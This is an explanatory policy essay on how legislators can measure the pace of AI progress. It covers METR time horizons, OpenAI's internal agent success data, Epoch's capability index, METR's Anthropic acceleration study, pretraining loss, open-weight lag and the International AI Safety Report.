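Even a well-maintained task suite shows only what models can do on that suite. METR's horizons come mostly from software tasks with clear instructions, but a minister reading the chart probably wants to know how quickly AI is changing work in offices, laboratories and hospitals. This is a question of construct validity, which means whether a number measures what its readers think it measures.

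A benchmark can overstate how able models are in real work, or how fast that ability is growing, and the two errors have different consequences for a law. Suppose the best models have a horizon of 40 hours on a test suite but one hour in ordinary office work. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the office horizon is 5.3 doublings behind and will reach 40 hours in about 19 months. If the office horizon doubles only once a year, it will take more than five years to reach 40 hours, and the gap will keep widening.

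### Other kinds of work

In 2025, METR applied its method to other fields and found that horizons in maths were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons in visual computer use, where a model operates programs by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. METR also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

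METR found that growth rates differed much less between fields than the horizons did, so a field with a much shorter horizon may be behind software rather than progressing more slowly. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a field whose horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter is roughly two years behind. This gives some support for using the software trend to estimate the pace of progress in other fields, but only where somebody has built a test that suits the method.

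The method also works only if the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for AI, and outside METR's suite it sometimes doesn't. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance software jobs with real prices. Expensive jobs presumably take longer, so models should fail them more often, but a METR researcher reported that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. The researcher could not explain this result.

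*Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026), one of the critiques that Nguyen and Fithian cite, covers a much broader range of jobs, including management and social services. A model succeeded at a task if its work was minimally sufficient without human edits. Models succeeded on roughly half to three-quarters of the tasks, and how long a task takes a human was a poor predictor of their success. The title refers to newer models improving on short and long tasks together, instead of mastering the short ones first.

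When success hardly depends on task length, the slope β in METR's formula is small, and a small change in the success rate can change the time horizon greatly. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on one-hour tasks from 50% to 60%. The horizon grows from 1 hour to 1.6 hours if the slope is 0.6, but to almost 17 hours if the slope is 0.1. For work of this kind, a legislator would learn more from the success rate on tasks of a fixed length, plotted by date.

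The results from Mertens and colleagues also suggest that benchmarks can understate AI's abilities. They found that by the third quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about a day, counting only the kinds of tasks a language model could attempt. On METR's current suite, GPT-4o, a leading model of that year, has a horizon of six minutes, about one-eightieth of an eight-hour day. Much of the difference must come from the standard for success, since a minimally sufficient document is easier to produce than a program that passes every test. But someone who used METR's chart in 2024 to judge what AI could do in an office would have greatly underestimated it.

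### When passing the test is not enough

In software, the more common problem is that the tests are too lenient. According to a March 2026 research note linked in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the people who maintain the software would not have accepted many of the code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench. A program can pass every test and still be hard to read or maintain, or break something that the tests do not cover. METR also found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on a scoring program.

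A moderate rejection rate can greatly shorten a time horizon. The example model in the section on computing a time horizon passed 98% of one-minute tasks and had a 50% horizon of 102 minutes. Suppose maintainers accept only 60% of its passing work, whatever the length of the task. The model then has to pass 83% of tasks to get half its work accepted, so its 50% horizon falls to about 16 minutes. It has no 80% horizon, because maintainers accept at most 60% of its work even on the easiest tasks.

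The doubling time need not change, though. If maintainers reject the same share of every model's passing work and the models' curves have the same slope, every 50% horizon shrinks by the same factor. Accepted work would grow more slowly than the benchmark suggests only if maintainers rejected a larger share of newer models' passing work, and faster if they rejected a smaller share. Legislators would therefore learn more from maintainers' decisions across several generations of models than from a single rejection rate.

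### Whether AI makes people faster

A randomised trial avoids the question of what counts as success by comparing how long real tasks take when they are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. In one such trial, METR found that early-2025 models slowed experienced open-source developers down. The best models at the time already had horizons of well over an hour on METR's suite, so a long horizon did not guarantee any practical benefit.

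METR's follow-up suggests that more recent models do speed developers up. This reversal within about a year is evidence that AI's real usefulness is growing rapidly, but METR now considers the trial method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk having to work without it. This left the tasks where AI helped least, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data showed. Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long any one task took.

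Speeding up some tasks does not speed up a whole project by the same amount. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about AI use within the company, points out that the work AI cannot do takes up a growing share of researchers' effort and becomes the bottleneck. If agents did half the work on a 100-hour project instantly, the project would still take 50 hours, so getting faster at that half could never more than double the project's speed.

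Accounts differ on how much AI is speeding up AI research at the leading companies. Google's safety report for a recent model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but not significantly accelerating it end to end. OpenAI says many of its staff have the impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study from November, which found that AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. These could all be true, since the companies use different models and the three accounts do not share a definition of acceleration.

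### The dispute over internal data

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on how often coding agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. Three days later, the writer Ramez Naam used these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) to argue that benchmark trends are badly misleading. He compared the internal results at OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index.

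When Naam matched the models, the horizons estimated from the index at an 80% success rate were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the frontier as of 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam concludes that AI is far less capable in real work than the charts suggest, and that the gap is growing.

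OpenAI's data comes from ordinary work. An AI classifier judges whether an agent succeeded at what a researcher asked for, and OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates of success without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
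|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Google's figures come from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. Naam credits OpenAI with setting the standard for this kind of disclosure and says Google is only starting to follow, so OpenAI's data is the better test of the argument.

The comparison with METR's horizons has several problems, and probably the most serious is that the human times may assume different levels of familiarity with the project. METR times people who are new to a project, and newcomers to METR's own software took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular staff. OpenAI's estimates are for "a human", which could easily mean a researcher who already knows the code. If so, OpenAI's 12-minute horizon corresponds to 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap shrinks to somewhere between twofold and sevenfold.

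The two organisations also define success differently. In METR's tests, the agent works without help and either finishes the task or fails. At OpenAI, a researcher can step in at any time, and the task then does not count as an unaided success, even if the agent would have finished it alone. OpenAI reported in September that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one intervention. Counting assisted successes would therefore have more than doubled the success rate in that band.

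Press coverage has already blurred the distinction between tasks that agents fail and tasks they complete with help. OpenAI put agents' unaided success rate at 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) states in its summary that agents fail 75% of such tasks, but they may have completed some of that 75% with help.

The mix of tasks differs too. METR builds tasks that today's models cannot do but models might in a year or two, and gives every model the same ones, while OpenAI's researchers delegate whatever they think is worth trying that day. Between August and mid-October, the unaided success rate ranged from the 25% noted above to 79% for monitoring training runs, so an average over all tasks depends heavily on how many of each kind researchers delegate.

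Naam's ratios therefore do not show how much benchmarks overstate ability. But the claim that benchmark horizons overstate the level of ability is well supported for software work, because METR's holistic scoring and its study of rejected code changes both showed that models do worse on realistic tasks than automatic tests suggest. The evidence from Mertens and colleagues is a reason not to extend that claim to every office job.

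### Three objections to Naam's comparison

Naam responds to critics in an addendum that covers three objections, and some simple arithmetic shows how much each of them could explain.

Some critics reasonably doubt that Epoch's index is the right starting point, since METR did not measure the horizons estimated from it. In METR's original study, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, so an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours should correspond to a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours. But Faisal's account of METR's November results says the best public models finish tasks of about a work week, or 40 hours. If that is roughly their 50% horizon, Naam's estimate for the frontier is about three or four times too high. Correcting for this would reduce the 133-fold gap to between 33 and 50, which is still very large.

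Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used hardly any Anthropic data, so a frontier estimate that includes Anthropic's models would make the other two companies' internal results look worse than they are. This could help explain why the frontier ratios are about four times as large as the model-matched ones, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare like with like. Naam blames the lack of data on Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI and required METR to redact the most compelling evidence from its study.

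The third objection is that some of the tasks researchers set are impossible. An experiment may depend on a file that no longer exists, or test an idea that cannot work. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, but OpenAI's researchers will inevitably set some in their daily work. Impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon most, for the same reason that rejected code changes did. If 20% of requests were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent would only just reach an 80% success rate.

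The two success rates for October give a rough idea of the effect. A curve like METR's, drawn through those rates at the middle of each band (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, not far from Naam's 12. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 34 minutes. If 30% were impossible, it would be about 78 minutes, nearly five times the original figure. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of a 33-fold gap, but only if they were very common, and even then they would not explain all of it.

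Several objections together might explain the gap, though none does alone. An insider's sense of how long tasks take could account for a factor of 5 to 18, and impossible tasks for another factor of 2 to 5. Their product ranges from 10 to 90, which easily includes Naam's model-matched ratios. Nobody can tell whether the factors are that large without knowing whose working time OpenAI's estimates refer to and how many of the tasks a skilled person could have finished.

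### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's claim about growth matters more to a legislator who wants to know how long a law will stay up to date. If real work lags behind the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, it is five doublings behind, or about 18 months at METR's latest rate. Legislators could allow for that delay and still use METR's trend, but not if the gap is widening.

Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. The published success rates support this finding only if the curves are drawn a certain way. The table below shows the horizons implied by the two bands in March and October, first with a separate slope for each month and then with one slope for both.

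| Horizon and method | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80%, shared slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 50%, shared slope | 37 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.5 months |

The same four success rates can therefore support a doubling time of 19 months or 3.5 months, the latter almost exactly matching METR's latest estimate for its own suite. With separate slopes, the 80% horizon barely moves because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattens the October curve and pushes its 80% point towards very short tasks.

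Neither version is reliable, because each curve is drawn through only two bands and an 80% horizon of a few minutes is far outside both. A shared slope predicted results better than separate ones on METR's suite, which is a reason to lean towards the faster figure. Success rates for tasks of 5, 15 and 30 minutes would be much better evidence than either curve. But Naam relies too heavily on the slow growth at 80%, given that the success rates themselves have at least doubled in seven months.

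Those rates also have a weakness. Researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do, which OpenAI acknowledges, according to EconoTimes. As agents improve, people tend to give them harder work, which can completely hide progress. In the invented example below, agents get 20 points better at both easy and hard tasks of the same length.

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of hard tasks | Overall success |
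|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| October | 80% | 30% | 60% | 50% |

The overall rate stays the same because hard tasks have become three times as common. The opposite can also happen if researchers learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them. OpenAI's grouping by human time corrects for tasks getting longer, but not for tasks of the same length getting harder or easier. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so those figures do not continue the series in its September post.

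Other evidence also mostly points to rapid improvement in real work. METR's trials first found that AI slowed work down and later that it sped work up, and its comparison of different fields found similar trends at very different levels of capability. The main reason for doubt is work that no program can check. Models have improved on METR's judgment tasks, which test this kind of work, but there is not yet a way to measure the rate of improvement from them. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the tasks, was not surprised that models fall short on them, and said much more work is needed. The claim that benchmarks overstate growth therefore remains unproven for software and research, and there is hardly any data to test it for most other jobs.

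OpenAI could test the claim directly by saving a few hundred requests its researchers made in one month and running each new model on them. Experienced staff would first remove the impossible requests and record how long the rest would take an insider and a newcomer. The same people could then grade the results without knowing which model produced them. This would keep the mix of tasks constant, remove the effect of interventions and put the results on a scale that outsiders could compare with METR's. In its September post, OpenAI argued that the law should require AI companies, itself included, to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. A legislature that took up the proposal would get a much more useful trend if it also required such a fixed sample.

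## Using capability indices and other measures of pace

Many disputes over time horizons are about how to measure the time people take to complete a task, such as whether to time an insider or a newcomer. Evaluators can avoid these disputes by using measures of pace that don't require human times, but those measures have their own weaknesses.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks of varying difficulty, so it can cover a longer period than any one of them. Epoch AI calculates it with the method that Ho and colleagues developed in their Rosetta Stone paper.

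Few models have taken every benchmark, and a plain average would favour those that took only easy ones. Epoch AI instead estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using this formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in ECI points. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores change around that point. The curve has the same S-shape as METR's, but it uses a benchmark's difficulty where METR uses the time a task takes a human.

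Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and only model B has taken both:

| Model (invented) | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability, with A set at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 22 |
| C | – | 73% | 32 |

B's score of 90% on the easy benchmark means odds of 9 to 1. Dividing ln 9 by 0.1 gives 22, so B is 22 points above that benchmark's difficulty. B scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, and the hard benchmark is 22 points harder than the easy one. C is 10 points above B, which puts it 32 points ahead of A, even though A and C have no test in common.

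This result depends entirely on B. If training on similar questions had raised B's score on the hard benchmark to 60%, that benchmark would look only 18 points harder than the easy one, and C would drop to 28 without having changed. In the real index, many models link the benchmarks, so one odd result matters less. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

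### The pace in points per year

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Its earlier estimate dated the acceleration to April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The two estimates are similar for the recent pace but differ on how slow progress was before.

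Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more careful test from April, in which Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. For ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

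The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. This benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies may not have trained their models for such conditions, though the data also included only about a year from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and maths, where software can check the answers, so they are weak evidence of acceleration in other work.

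In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes this as above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 would have given about 168, so the new model was five or six months ahead of that pace. But the uncertainty in a single score can be larger than that. In a table from Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161 with an interval of 158 to 170, a range of 12 points, or about ten months of progress at that rate.

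### What a point is worth

An ECI value on its own is "an abstract number", as Epoch AI puts it. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Zero on this scale does not mean no ability, so GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To make the numbers more concrete, Epoch AI converts them back into expected scores on particular benchmarks, such as WeirdML and the reasoning puzzles of ARC-AGI:

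| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten ECI points add 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other, and neither figure would mean much to a legislator unfamiliar with the tests. At an ECI of 174, the formula predicts about 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI. The index is therefore also subject to saturation, and it will stop distinguishing new models unless people keep writing harder benchmarks.

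Ratios of growth rates are more meaningful than ratios of scores. If Epoch AI had fixed the same two models at 0 and 100, every yearly rate would be five times as large, but the pace for reasoning models would still be 2.3 times the pace for the others. Comparing growth rates still assumes that a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same gain as going from 115 to 130. The formula determines how the points are spaced, and a different formula could turn a steady climb into an acceleration. METR's horizons use a different scale, and their growth sped up at about the same time, which is some reassurance.

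### METR's study of Anthropic

METR used an index of this kind to examine whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, up to the end of October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI, which METR used to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

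| METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment for Anthropic | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower, at 1.4. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. A legislator who wants to know how fast the whole frontier is moving should give the 1.4 figure at least as much weight as the 1.9.

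A government institute that tests only released models could recognise an acceleration months after their developer does. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the trend in Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump at the first Mythos model, with no other change of pace. That explanation is much harder to defend when the company's unreleased models are included.

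METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's own help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that help adds 0.8 times the old pace, so without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

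If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly calculates this speed-up, without having worked on the study or seen the redacted parts. Progress comes from more computing and better methods. If computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the guess to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with that guess. But the result is sensitive to the assumption of equal importance.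 If researchers' work mattered twice as much as computing, the range before Cotra's adjustment would be only about three to five times.

The forum user nostalgebraist (2024) offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and is still active. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's twofold speed-up came in late 2025 and is visible in the ordinary ECI. It may therefore be the same change a year later, which could have happened without AI doing much of the research.

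This explanation is plausible for the start of the acceleration, where METR also sees other causes. If it is correct, the pace should rise once and then hold steady, whereas growing help from AI should make the pace keep rising. One year of scores is too little to distinguish these patterns. The cause matters for policy, partly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for acceleration caused by AI.

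METR may have had better evidence on this point, but the public can't see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Cotra, the redacted parts include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Published numbers therefore support the twofold pace, but readers have to trust METR on the 80%. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let legislators check the claim without giving the details to Anthropic's competitors.

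### Pretraining loss

Companies also have a measure that comes straight from training, called loss. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers calculate it by averaging the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each correct token, then reversing the sign. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

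Measuring loss requires no human completion times, scaffolds or graders, and loss doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of its models' losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that all developers should use the measure. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, they correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

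*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

The factor of seven is so large partly because the earlier period was so slow. Another post by Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, despite being released nearly three years apart. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the average over the whole period, roughly 0.05 a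 year, is a fairer guide to the long-run pace, and it is only about twice the earlier rate. gw does not claim to be certain, but this explanation is simpler than a sevenfold speed-up in research. A few more models should show whether the fast decline continues once OpenAI has caught up.

The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, worries that the curve's shape may be an artifact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the loss even if the model predicts equally well. For the same reason, outsiders can't directly compare one company's losses with another's. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), so readers can at least compare the direction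 and shape of the two companies' curves.

### What loss leaves out

After pretraining, reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. As Kaplan explains, loss does not depend on this stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year. A minister who had followed only OpenAI's loss between 2023 and 2025 would have thought that AI was not improving, even though the best time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

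In 2026 the mismatch was in the opposite direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR research note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss has broken its trend while ECI and a second capability index have not. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Benchmark scores depend on this skill as well as on pretraining, so better prediction need not raise them as much as the loss curve suggests. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

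Loss also doesn't predict which abilities will appear, or when. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the recent rate, or about three to four years at the old one. But loss doesn't show whether those capabilities would be in medicine, cyber attacks or something else, which a legislator would need to know to decide what to regulate.

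Pachocki wants companies to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they can monitor their models well enough. This would turn a trend measure into something like a pass-fail test. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Loss would then become a worse measure of the trend, because it would level off while abilities kept growing.

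### Lag in months

A lag is easier to explain because it is measured in months. It is the time between the first frontier model reaching a given score and the first open-weight model matching it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, so the lag roughly indicates how long an ability is available only under a company's controls.

In its trends report, AISI used other organisations' data to put the lag of open-weight models at four to eight months, and found that it had narrowed over the previous two years. In later estimates for cyber security, AISI's own tests gave four to seven months in July 2026, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave six to seven in October. These figures come from different tests, so they can't show whether the lag has changed, but there is no sign that open-weight models have caught up.

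Epoch AI's ECI scores can be used to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, scores 152.7. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from November 2025, scores 153.4, which suggests a lag of about seven months. But the interval for GLM-5.2's score runs from 149.0 to 159.7. The bottom of that range matches closed models from about ten months earlier, and the top matches closed models from only about two months earlier. A lag based on one pair of models is therefore very imprecise, and an average over many pairs is safer.

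The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. SemiAnalysis dates the first closing of the gap to December 2024, when the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. But three months earlier, OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which changed both the relevant benchmarks and the gap. A legislator told in December 2024 that open models had caught up would have needed to know that this was true of GPT-4o's generation but not of the frontier.

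The gap in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant. When the frontier gains 14 points a year, a model seven months behind is about 8 points behind. If the frontier moved twice as fast, the same lag would mean a gap of about 16 points. The lag shows how soon a known ability will spread, but policymakers also need the frontier's growth rate to know how far ahead the best closed models are.

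Another measure of pace is how many months a model keeps the top score. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year from March 2023, and by Epoch AI's count the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Both faster progress and stronger competition shorten leads. If three equally good companies take turns releasing models, each will lead for a shorter time than a single dominant company would, even if the frontier rises no faster.

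## Combining evidence for many governments

Time horizons, capability indices, pretraining loss and lags measure the pace of AI progress on different scales, and few ministers have time to reconcile them. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews this evidence for governments by collecting published research, assessing how far to trust it, and describing the result in terms that officials from very different countries can accept.

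### Who writes it and who can change it

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026 under the mandate from the Bletchley Park summit. Bengio led the team of just over 30 people who wrote it, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior academics, civil society groups, 18 companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of the panel.

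The panel gives only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. By contrast, Geden (2025) describes how member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and some of its authors agree on the Summary for Policymakers together, which produces an official view that delegates to UN climate talks seldom question. Governments can't weaken Bengio's report in this way, but they also haven't committed themselves to its findings, so a minister who dislikes one can more easily ignore it.

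China nominated a panel member, but the United States, where companies develop most frontier models, did not. Bengio said the US commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The government with the most direct power over the leading developers has therefore not endorsed the evidence, though this doesn't make the evidence any weaker.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so governments with opposing policies can support the same text. But it comes close to giving advice in places. Bengio and colleagues call contingency planning across several scenarios essential and write that regulators will need to consider rules that can withstand rapid changes in the pace of progress.

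### The trend measures it reports

The February edition relies mainly on METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to measure the pace of change. By late 2025, AI agents could complete some software tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents could complete had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. If that rate continued, agents would complete hours-long projects by 2027 or 2028 and days-long ones by the end of the decade.

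Leading with the 80% figure makes sense for readers who will take "can complete" to mean "can usually complete". Bengio and colleagues also warn that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions. They add the common caveat that test tasks are tidier than real work, and note that few projections exist for fields outside software.

The seven-month figure is harder to defend as a guide to the current pace. It was a fair average since 2019, but in January 2026 METR published a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. Earlier figures from the report's own team also pointed to faster growth. In October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) stated that the 50% horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, which implies a doubling time of about four months. One year is a short period for such an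 estimate, but the seven-month and 131-day rates lead to very different projections. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. By January 2030, that would grow to about 80 hours, or two working weeks, at the seven-month rate, and to about 2,100 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, at the 131-day rate.

The report also tracks the inputs to AI development. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold. Better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. Bengio and colleagues caution that researchers cannot reliably use these inputs to predict when a particular ability will appear.

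Even with this much review, some figures conflict. In the chapter on future capabilities, the summary gives possible growth in training compute by 2030 as 125-fold, while the main text gives about 3,000-fold. Fivefold yearly growth produces the first figure in three years and the second in five, but the chapter does not explain the difference. A legislator setting a limit on training compute would estimate very differently how long it would last, depending on which figure they used.

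The description of time horizons has a similar problem. According to the report, models that succeed half the time on 2.5-hour tasks succeed less than 25% of the time on four-hour tasks. A curve like METR's, drawn through that 50% horizon and the report's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, gives a success rate of about 41% at four hours. The lower figure may come from raw results on a few long tasks, but readers can't tell whether it does.

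### How it describes uneven abilities

Bengio and colleagues call AI's abilities "jagged", meaning that a model can do very well at a hard task and fail at an easier one. In 2025, leading systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, yet models often miscounted the objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent's whole task. An average score hides such failures, so the report also lists what most experts agreed AI could not yet do:

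- carry out multi-day projects independently
- write text with very high reliability that it contains no false statements
- do useful physical work such as housework
- solve maths and science problems that need new insight
- work as well in languages with little online text as in English

At least two of these items look out of date by the end of 2026. In METR's November results, the best public models could do tasks that take people about a work week, and one of OpenAI's models has produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. If each edition repeated the same list and marked what had changed, any legislator could follow the trend without knowing what a time horizon is.

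A report for governments around the world should account for how AI performance varies by language and culture. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the US but 12% of those about Ethiopia. In another study, covering 83 languages, models performed much worse in languages with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. Most capability tests are in English, so an Ethiopian legislator cannot assume that published trends apply to Amharic. Both studies measured the gap only once, so they cannot show whether it is closing.

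### Four paths to 2030

The OECD developed four scenarios for the report, each with a historical comparison.

| Path | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but needs substantial human support | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that handles some longer tasks but struggles to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after its "golden era" |
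| Progress continues | Completes many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

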